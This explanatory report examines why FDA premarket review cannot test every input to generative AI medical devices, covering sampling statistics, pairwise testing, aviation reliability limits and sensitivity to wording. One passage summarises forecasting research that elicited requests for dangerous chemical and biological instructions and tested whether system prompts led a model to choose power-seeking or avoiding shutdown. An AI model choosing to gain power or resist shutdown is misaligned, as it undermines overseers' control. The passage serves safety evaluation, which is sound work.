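# Why premarket review of generative AI medical devices cannot cover every input

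## What does premarket review ask of a medical device?

Premarket review is a regulator's assessment of a medical device before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker submits a description of the device, a statement of what it is for, and evidence that it is safe and works. For software that analyzes scans or test results, much of this evidence comes from running it on a sample of cases like those it will process in hospitals.

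A generative AI-enabled device is a medical device whose main function depends on a model that generates text, images or other content. Its users may be able to type, say or photograph whatever they like. The model is often a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks, and the device maker usually did not train it. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for a panel of outside advisers, FDA called it unreasonable to evaluate every input that such a model might receive. How much this matters depends on what premarket review requires of a device.

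### When software counts as a device

US law defines a device by its purpose. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an article is a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Software alone can meet that definition. Section 520(o) excludes some software functions, such as administrative support for a hospital or encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. Other functions meet the definition but pose so little risk that FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against them, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One example in FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) is an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

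The scheme therefore depends on intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients the maker has in mind. FDA does not have to accept the maker's own account and can infer intent from advertising, product design and distribution. The same model can be part of one product that is a device and another that is not. A chatbot that helps to train medical students is probably not a device, whereas a chatbot that analyses one patient's symptoms and recommends a treatment is. A foundation model on its own generally has no medical purpose, so FDA does not regulate it as a device. A company that builds it into a product with a medical purpose becomes the device maker and is responsible for the safety of the whole product.

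A device's intended use also determines what a fair test looks like, because it determines which patients belong in the sample and which errors do harm. A generative model can make that use unclear. FDA imagined an app that summarises any interactions reported in the literature between a herb and a drug the user enters. A conventional version would fall under enforcement discretion. With a poorly controlled generative model, the app might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice it was never meant to give. It might also hallucinate, making up an interaction that can look authentic. A tool for summarising consultations has the same weakness, since a hallucinated diagnosis turns a clerical product into a diagnostic one.

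### Three routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Nearly all are subject to general controls, such as registration with the agency, reporting of injuries and malfunctions, and rules on manufacturing quality. Most of the lowest-risk devices need nothing more and are exempt from premarket review. For moderate-risk devices, FDA can add special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as clinical data or particular warnings on the label. A device that needs review takes one of three routes.

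| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device (a "predicate") already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | General and special controls are enough to make this new type of device safe and effective |
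| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, with no comparison to lean on |

In the 510(k) route, FDA's largest premarket programme, reviewers compare a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA thought a generative device would probably fail this comparison with a non-generative predicate, even if both had the same intended use. The first generative device of any type would then likely need De Novo classification or premarket approval, where its maker cannot rely on an earlier device's record.

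On every route, FDA looks for "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which federal regulations define at 21 CFR 860.7. There is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, provided that people use it for its intended purpose and with adequate directions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness when the device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for.

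This standard concerns probabilities across a population of patients. It has never required a maker to show that no input can produce a harmful output, so a device does not fail it just because FDA cannot try every input. It is harder to determine whether results on the inputs a maker tested support a judgement about the rest. FDA can also accept some uncertainty when a device goes on sale, and its general guidance on benefit and risk allows data collected afterwards to resolve part of it.

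### Testing software that reads a scan

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, many of which analyse medical images. To see how makers test these imaging devices, suppose a company has software that flags suspected bleeding in the brain on a CT scan.

The input is a head scan in a standard file type from listed kinds of scanner, and the software can reject anything else. The output is a flag or no flag. The model is also "locked", which in FDA's glossary means that it returns the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorised any AI-enabled device with an unlocked model.

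For the test, the company collects scans that were not used in training. They should resemble the scans the device will analyse in practice, with a similar mix of patient ages and sexes, scanner makes and bleed sizes. Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, said makers should validate AI in the population it is intended for, MedTech Dive reported. Radiologists then label each scan, and their labels are treated as the correct answers.

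Say the company has 200 scans with a bleed and 300 without. The software flags 184 of the 200, so its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that it catches, is 92%. It stays silent on 270 of the 300, so its specificity, the share of healthy scans that it leaves alone, is 90%. Another sample would have given slightly different figures, and a confidence interval expresses how different. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

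p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 88% to 96% for sensitivity and 87% to 93% for specificity. Four times as many scans would halve the width. The company can fix a pass mark beforehand, for instance that the lower end of the sensitivity interval must stay above 80%. It would also report results for subgroups, where the numbers get thin quickly. If only 20 of the bleeds were in patients under 40 and the software caught 18 of them, the interval for that group would be more than 25 percentage points wide.

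FDA has not settled every detail of this kind of review. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers AI-enabled devices in general, including what makers should submit. FDA then put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its agenda for fiscal 2026. The agency has not rushed to drop the review, either. In 2026 it turned down a petition to exempt some radiology detection software from part of the 510(k) requirements, according to *This Week at FDA*, a digest from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

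The arithmetic is simple because each scan has one right answer, the software always returns the same answer for the same scan, and the company can say which population the 500 scans represent. Reviewers cannot assume any of these three things for a generative model because of how it works.

### How a generative model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 words takes a few hundred passes through the model.

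The scores depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the text in its training data. A foundation model has billions of them. The scores reflect which words tend to follow which, and FDA pointed out that some of these patterns may come from material unrelated to the medical question. The procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a fluent false sentence can score as well as a true one.

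How the software picks a token depends on its sampling settings. The best known is temperature. If token i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose a reply to a patient has reached "You should see a doctor", and the only likely next words are "today", "soon" and "if", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "today" 67% of the time, so about a third of patients who sent the same message would read something else. The chance of "today" rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the top-scoring word approaches 100%. The top-k setting limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and the top-p setting limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

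FDA used the word "parameters" for the numbers a model learns in training and, a page later, for the sampling settings temperature, top-k and top-p. The two need separate names because a device maker can often choose the sampling settings and report them to FDA, while the learned numbers may be a trade secret of the company that trained the model.

A prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. It includes the user's question and usually standing instructions from the device maker, earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps laboratory results from the patient's record. Changing the prompt can completely change the answer without altering the model's parameters. Fine-tuning alters the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations between doctors and patients. FDA wants details of fine-tuning from device makers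 because it may determine what the device is for.

FDA defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. A generative model with frozen parameters meets the first condition but, at any ordinary temperature setting, fails the second. If the model runs on another company's computers and the device maker accesses it over the internet, the maker may not be able to promise even that the parameters will stay frozen.

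Scoring also gets harder, because two correct replies can use quite different words, and a reply that is right in nine sentences can be dangerous in the tenth. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team develops measures for AI-written medical reports, told the agency's advisers that standard measures of textual similarity fail to capture medical context. At the same meeting, FDA's Aldo Badano compared the available ways of evaluating generative devices. Standardised datasets allow large-scale comparison, but developers may end up fitting their models to the test. Expert judgement is clinically relevant but slow, costly and subjective. Automated scoring by another model needs careful oversight because the two models may not be independent.

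### What FDA said in November 2024

The passage behind the present debate takes up a few sentences of FDA's 2024 briefing. It starts from the size of foundation models: with billions of parameters, a small change to the input, such as a slightly different phrasing of a request, can produce a different output. From there FDA moved to the conclusion that "it is unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and then added two complications. Taken apart, the passage makes three claims:

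1. When a device accepts open-ended inputs, nobody can reasonably evaluate all of them.
2. The task is less feasible still when the developer of a third-party model does not disclose its parameters.
3. Emergent or unanticipated behaviour is hard to evaluate before a device goes on sale.

The FDA inferred that monitoring after sale should complement premarket review. It cited no study for any of the three claims, and the briefing opens with a disclaimer that it is for discussion and proposes no change of policy. The claims are reasonable starting points but need testing.

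Read literally, FDA's 2024 claim about open-ended inputs is true, but it rules out only complete coverage, which no device has ever had. Nobody tests every possible CT scan either. By 2026 FDA was making a stronger claim. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that evaluation has traditionally relied on "a representative sample of device inputs and outputs", and that for generative devices the range may be too large for this to be practical. This casts doubt on sampling, the method used in place of complete coverage in the brain scan example.

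Publishing a model's hidden parameters would not make it possible to try every input, so if disclosure helps a reviewer, it must help in some other way, which FDA did not specify. In its briefing, FDA explains that device makers may be unable to learn a foundation model's architecture, its training method or the contents of its training data, and may have little control over changes to it. Under an older FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, a maker who uses such software generally gives up control of its life cycle but "still bears the responsibility" for the device.

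FDA uses "emergent" in two ways. Its glossary applies the word to a foundation model's ability to perform tasks that its developers did not specifically train it for, which is a large part of why companies want such models. In the passage, FDA paired the word with "unanticipated", and the concern there is behaviour that the developers did not design and that earlier tests gave no reason to expect.

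Monitoring can complement review only if it catches the failures that review misses, and catches them soon enough to matter. FDA did not state this premise, but the inference depends on it.

### From the advisory committee to the discussion paper

FDA wrote the 2024 briefing for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, held on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee still wanted the conventional measures of sensitivity and specificity for diagnostic devices, with results for different populations and settings. It also wanted repeatability, hallucination rates, the severity of errors and the results of stress tests. It conceded that makers might struggle to supply all this information for a device built on a third-party model, and in such cases it put more weight on a monitoring plan, which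 FDA would examine before sale.

The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative devices for mental health, including chatbots that act as therapists. None of the AI-enabled devices FDA had authorised by then was for mental health. The agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, all without AI and typically available by prescription. Each addressed a specific condition, such as insomnia, and FDA wanted to know how to handle a chatbot that its maker might offer for several conditions.

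On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device specialist at a law firm, counts 26 questions in the paper. They cover risk assessment, a proposal to examine devices somewhat like medical trainees, monitoring after sale, confidential files on foundation models, and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

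The paper is not binding. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces it, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy, and does not set out what evidence FDA will expect in future submissions. FDA also declined to say whether current law would allow the approaches the paper discusses. Lenz thinks that the premarket ideas fit existing processes and that some of the postmarket ones may need new powers.

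The law firm Covington wrote in a client note, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that many companies had expected draft guidance at this point. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, and the history of AI devices supports the warning. FDA issued a discussion paper on them in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy case by case. As early as 2020, it accepted the first predetermined change control plans, which list changes a maker may later introduce without a new submission. Congress authorised these plans several years later. Covington also notes that FDA left two basic questions of device law unanswered: which generative functions count as devices, and how its new scale of risk relates to the three existing classes.

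Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. A spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the exercise would "inform the development of future guidance". FDA was still only planning to develop a policy as of 3 November, the date of the latest news, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

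## How many inputs are possible, and what can a sample of them show?

Suppose a patient reports symptoms by answering 12 questions, each with five possible answers. There are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sets of answers. A computer that tried a thousand a second would test them all in three days.

Using a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a user could type 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different messages of exactly 20 words into a text box. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ messages. A computer testing a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them.

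The input also includes more than the latest message. At the tenth message, the model processes the previous nine as well, and ten messages of 20 words have about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible wordings. The user may also attach a photograph. If the device adds the patient's record to the prompt, the same question becomes a different input for every patient. FDA's 2024 briefing gave the example of a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from laboratory results, vital signs and a free-text description of the case. Its developers may never have seen the particular combination that a user enters.

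Because the software picks words at random, one input can also produce many outputs. Suppose a message draws a dangerous reply in 1% of runs. A tester who sends it once will miss the problem 99% of the time, and needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend running each case repeatedly. They also suggest using settings that reduce randomness and starting a fresh session for each case, so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. Those two measures make a test easier to repeat but can make it less like real use. If the device runs at a higher temperature (a setting that increases randomness) and remembers the conversation, its maker has to test it that way too.

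A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a device hard to test, though. One slice of a CT scan is typically a grid of 512 by 512 points, each with one of 4,096 brightness levels. The number of possible slices has more than 900,000 digits and is far larger than the number of possible messages. Yet a test on 500 scans can give a useful estimate of how well software finds bleeding in the brain. The difficulty of testing depends more on whether testers know which inputs the device will treat alike and how often each kind will occur.

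### Why testers can cope with conventional software

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If an infusion pump sounds an alarm when the flow exceeds 300 ml an hour, then flows of 350 and 360 normally take the same path through the code, and one test can cover both. Testers add cases at 299, 300 and 301, because programmers often make mistakes at a limit. Two or more settings that are each harmless alone can still cause a failure together.

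In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), Wallace and Kuhn, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected 383 medical device recalls that manufacturers made because of software between 1983 and 1997. They could identify the type of fault in 342. For 109 of these, the recall report had enough detail to show which conditions triggered the failure.

Many of the faults needed only one condition. One device let a user set the upper carbon dioxide alarm above its permitted limit without any warning, and a single test with too high a value would have exposed the fault. Others needed two conditions, as when a ventilator could fail if its altitude setting was zero metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two. The most complex needed four: the patient had taken a dose on demand, 31 days had passed,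 nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

If failures rarely need more than two conditions, a tester doesn't have to try every combination of settings. It is enough to try every pair. Take an imaginary pump with three settings of two options each. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair:

| Test | Dosing mode | Power | Extra dose |
|---|---|---|---|
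| 1 | By body weight | Battery | Yes |
| 2 | By body weight | Mains | No |
| 3 | Fixed rate | Battery | No |
| 4 | Fixed rate | Mains | Yes |

A fault that appears only when the pump gives an extra dose in body-weight mode will show up in test 1, whatever the power source. With more settings, the reduction in the number of tests is much larger. Wallace and Kuhn considered a device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. The inputs form 190 pairs, and each pair can be set in 100 ways, so there are 19,000 pairs of settings. Each test covers 190 of these, and a known method covers all 19,000 in 180 tests.

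The device in this example has as many combinations of settings as there were sensible 20-word messages in the earlier example. Yet 180 tests would expose any fault that depends on one or two settings, provided the tester recognised the wrong result. Of the 109 recalls, 106 involved faults of this kind, or 97% (Wallace and Kuhn give 98%).

The study has weaknesses. The other 233 reports were too vague to judge, and many gave the cause only as "software error". A fault that needs five conditions at once may also go unnoticed for years and never lead to a recall, which would make simple faults look more common in the sample than they are. None of the failures had caused death or serious injury. The devices are also old, and according to the National Academies, software's share of recalls later nearly doubled from the 6% seen in that period. Even so, the study gives testers of conventional devices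 empirical reason to expect that a few hundred well-chosen tests will find most faults.

### Free text comes without a list of settings

Pairwise testing starts with a list of inputs and their possible settings. A pump's design documents contain this list. But a patient using a generative AI device might type, "Headache since Tuesday, worse lying down, and I'm on blood thinners. Could it be the new pillow?" A tester can pick out the symptom, its duration, the aggravating position and the medicine. The reply might also depend on the order of these facts, the casual tone, a spelling mistake or the patient's theory about the pillow, and the tester has no document showing which of these matter.

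No one can find the list of message types by reading the model, either. A pump's program contains explicit conditions, such as whether the flow is above 300. A language model has no line of code that separates one kind of message from another, so the only way to learn how much a change of phrasing alters the answer is to measure it.

A maker can still avoid obvious gaps by drawing up its own list, for example ten age groups, 30 symptoms, 20 medicines and five languages, and generating messages that cover every pair. But Wallace and Kuhn's result does not carry over to this method, because they found that faults in conventional code depended on few conditions, and nobody has shown the same for a language model's failures. The 180 tests also required a way to recognise a wrong result. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that machine learning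 often has no single expected answer to check against.

### What a clean test record proves

Without a way to choose a few cases that stand for all the others, a maker can draw cases at random and use statistics. Let p be the probability that the device fails on a case drawn at random from real use. The chance that it gets through one case without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester has seen no failures, how large could p be before such a clean record became implausible? By convention, implausible means less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

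n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. It works well for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

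To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a device maker needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A device that fails once in 10,000 uses will still produce about 100 failures in a million uses. With only 500 cases without a failure, 500 being the number of scans in the brain-bleed test, a maker could rule out only rates above 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses.

If one failure occurs, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the maker needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. Requiring zero failures can also reject good devices. A device with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases.

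The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A random sample of 30,000 is as informative about 10⁹⁴ messages as about 244 million forms, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. This weakens FDA's 2026 argument, quoted by Eglovitch, that the range of inputs may be too large for sampling. A large range makes it harder to tell whether a sample is representative, but it doesn't make a representative sample less informative. If the failures that matter are rare, the sample has to be large even when the range is narrow.

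*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious 95% limit can mislead when someone uses it in further calculations. Suppose a maker checks 1,000 replies for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The limit for each kind is 0.3%, and adding them up gives 3%. But none of the 1,000 replies was harmful in any way, so the limit for harm of any kind is also 0.3%. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate instead, which combines the test results with prior knowledge of the failure rate. For a new kind of generative device, people may know very little about that rate, and the maker and the reviewer could reasonably disagree about it.

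### Subgroups multiply the number of cases

A device can perform well on average but serve one group badly. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to choose subgroups in advance, including ones defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and to report results for each. The rule of three then applies to each group separately. Four age bands, two sexes and five languages make 40 groups. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 in every group would take 30,000 cases per group, or 1.2 million in total.

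Random sampling is an especially poor way to study small groups. If 1% of users write in Vietnamese, a random sample of 30,000 messages contains about 300 of theirs. Even if the device handles all 300 without a failure, the maker can rule out only a failure rate above 1% for those users, which is 100 times the limit it can claim for users as a whole.

A random sample also shows little about rare emergencies. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone with suicidal thoughts. A random sample of 30,000 messages will include about 30 of these. If the device handles them all safely, that rules out a failure rate above roughly 10% in that situation. If the maker instead collects 3,000 such messages and the device handles them all safely, the limit falls to 0.1%, or at most one such failure per million messages overall. This approach requires much less testing, but it works only for dangers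 the maker has thought of, and the overall figure depends on knowing how common they are.

### Four assumptions behind the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that the cases are representative and independent, that someone grades every reply correctly, and that the device on sale is the one the maker tested. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with a generative device than with software that reads scans.

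A representative sample contains each kind of input in the proportion found in real use, known as the deployment distribution. A hospital already has thousands of head scans on file, but before a chatbot goes on sale, nobody has a record of the messages its users will send. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive clinical cases, so that the sample includes ambiguous patients as well as textbook ones. This helps, but a clinical record contains what a doctor wrote after examining the patient, which differs from what a frightened person at home will type. Published case reports are convenient, but the model may have been trained on them, in which case it would do better in the test than in practice.

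Test cases are not independent when many are versions of the same one. A maker might write 300 patient stories and have a program reword each in 100 ways, for a total of 30,000 cases. If failures on versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction is to divide 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 594 independent cases. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.5%, some 50 times higher than the 0.01% calculated by treating all 30,000 cases as independent.

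If graders miss one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate is a quarter higher than calculated. Clinicians would also need 1,000 hours to grade 30,000 replies at two minutes each. A second model could save time by doing most of the grading, but any mistake that neither model detects would go uncounted.

The last assumption holds only while the model stays the same. McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators specify a locked version. If the supplier replaces that version, a strict statistician would restart the count.

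### The limits that aircraft engineers found

Aviation engineers had already faced this arithmetic, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. On average, such a system runs for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

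The two NASA researchers also examined a possible short cut, the reliability growth model. Programs tend to improve as programmers find and fix bugs, and the model extrapolates that trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the removal of one bug to 0.0008 after the removal of six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend would be even less dependable for a generative model, because new instructions or further training meant to correct one reply can make a previously correct one wrong.

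Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a much shorter testing time for systems that receive few inputs, an exception that suits a chatbot better than an aircraft. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail during a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer. If testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, such a system would need 1.32 years of testing to reach the same target. Butler and Finelli thought this exception was of little use for the systems they studied. They added that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

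The main limit on testing a medical chatbot is the time clinicians need to grade its replies. Showing that it gives no more than one dangerous reply in a million takes about three million test replies, none of them dangerous. At one reply a second, a single copy of the model could generate them in 35 days. If clinicians spent two minutes grading each one, they would need 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

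Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all the available evidence combined would fall short of what some critical systems required, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that this conclusion still held. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the testing equipment and the grading could be trusted.

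They denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had cited them for one. What a test can establish depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence someone wants. Where the evidence is too weak to support a target, they thought a regulator could set a less demanding one and openly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini similarly suggested that when nobody can support a claim, a more modest version may be provable.

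### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

The rule of three treats all clean cases alike, but some are closer to failure than others. A message that drew a safe reply in the test might still draw a dangerous one once in 200 runs, while another may never do so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the model developer Anthropic, used this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test message, they estimated the probability that it would draw a particular unwanted reply, which they called its elicitation probability. They then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of messages.

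The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Suppose one message in n has a score of at least ψ. For a wide family of distributions, the theory predicts that the highest values of ψ lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of messages expected in use.

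Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the worst of 100 messages typically has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1%. The tenfold increase in messages has then cut −ln p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, the worst of 10,000 messages will draw the unwanted reply 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will draw it 13% of the time. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 messages once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

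To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it would falsely reassure a developer. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

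In most of these trials, the unwanted reply was one specific harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. Real harm can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

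Another experiment was closer to the situation of a device maker, who gives a general model standing instructions for one job. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether any set made the model choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any set were off by 5 percentage points on average. They cautioned that multiple-choice answers might not reflect behaviour in open conversation.

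Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single message is especially risky. If 100,000 users each send a message with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one user receives a harmful reply.

This method improves on counting cases without failures, and a maker could use it before sale to discover that a test was too small. But it would only weakly support a claim that a device is safe. The forecasts came without margins of error, and a tenfold error is the difference between one failure in 1,000 uses and one in 100. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The requests were synthetic, the models are now old, and the test and the larger set came from the same source, so the experiments did not show how well the forecasts hold when real users' messages differ from the test messages. A tester also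 has to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, so the method cannot estimate how many kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

### Nobody tests drugs exhaustively either

Regulators accept incomplete testing of other products, so it may seem unfair to ask so much of generative devices. They approve drugs after trials on a small fraction of the people who will take them. FDA has also long accepted incomplete testing of software. *General Principles of Software Validation*, FDA guidance written long before today's chatbots, says that most software is too complex to test exhaustively. That passage still stands, because FDA has since replaced only the guidance's sixth section. Strigini pointed out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, although no test could have shown in advance that its software met the one-in-a-billion target.

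Testing does not need to cover every possible input to be useful. A sample can support the conclusion that, on similar cases, the tested version of a device makes a particular kind of error less often than a stated rate. If the error is common, the sample can be small. A few hundred consultations are enough to show whether a summarising tool leaves out a medicine in 2% of its notes or in 10%. Sampling becomes difficult when errors are both rare and severe, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts once in 50,000 conversations.

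The comparison with drugs also fails because patients in a trial can represent later patients better than a sample of chatbot requests can represent later requests. A drug trial has written criteria for which patients may join, and doctors can prescribe the drug to similar patients afterwards. Chatbot users decide for themselves what to ask, based partly on what they have learned the chatbot can do. Jones and colleagues point out that hostile users adapt to a model, and that others take it into new settings as its abilities grow. A sample collected before sale cannot include requests that people will think of only after months of use.

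Drug regulators can also rely on evidence from outside the trial. Laboratory work, animal studies and measurements at several doses give them reasons to expect that untested patients will respond much like tested ones. Engineers can read a pump's code to judge how it will handle untested inputs. A maker who builds on a foundation model has fewer such reasons to expect that the device will treat an untested message like a similar tested one.

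FDA's software guidance addressed incomplete testing by telling makers to concentrate on preventing defects while they write the software, since they could not "test quality into" it afterwards. A company that buys access to a finished foundation model had no part in training it, so it has to rely more heavily on testing, which the guidance called "very limited" in its ability to find hidden defects.

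## How much does the wording of an input change the answer?

Before a device goes on sale, its maker seldom has a random sample of real messages. The maker usually tests a few hundred cases, each worded in one or two ways, and assumes the results hold for all the other ways patients might describe the same problem. That assumption is reasonable only if similar messages get similar answers.

### Why a small change can matter

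A language model uses every token of the prompt to compute the scores for the next word, so even a spelling mistake can shift all of them a little. Suppose a model is about to start its advice to someone with a headache. "Rest" has a score of 2.0 and "Go", as in "Go to hospital", has 1.8. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring all other words, the model writes "Rest" 55% of the time. If a different phrasing of the message raises the score of "Go" by 0.4, the probability of "Rest" falls to 45%. If the scores were 5 and 1, the same shift would lower it only from 98% to 97%. Wording should therefore matter most in borderline cases, where different pieces of advice have nearly equal scores.

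The opening word affects the rest of the reply because the model includes it in the text it uses to score the next words. After "Rest", words about dark rooms and painkillers score higher than words about brain scans, and the software does not go back to change the opening. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has a chance to correct itself, although an early mistake in the reasoning can also affect what follows.

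Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but different phrasings can still get different answers. Near zero, the patient with the first phrasing would always read "Rest" and the patient with the second would always read "Go". A tester who sent each message ten times would get ten identical answers and might conclude that the device was stable. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a simulation with 30 symptom descriptions in Japanese, found that near-deterministic settings made answers more repeatable, but the model still underrated the urgency of some warning signs.

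At ordinary sampling temperatures, a model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice. An experiment on wording therefore has to show that rewording a message changes the advice more often than resending it unchanged.

### Typing errors, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed each of about 200 patient questions in nine ways. Some questions came from a Reddit forum and others were attached to invented summaries of cancer patients. The changes were swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the tone uncertain or colourful, adding exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and putting the whole message into capitals or lower case. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. The smaller Llama 3 model then recorded whether each reply, including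 its own, advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

On average, rewording a message changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than repeating the same message did. The difference was 2.8 points for advice about seeing a clinician and 3.2 for tests and referrals. Colourful language had the largest effect on the home-management advice, at 12.9 points, but a small language model had rewritten those messages and may have altered some facts. Typing errors and extra spaces give clearer evidence of the effect of wording because a simple program inserted them. They changed the home-management advice 7.0 and 6.4 points more often, respectively.

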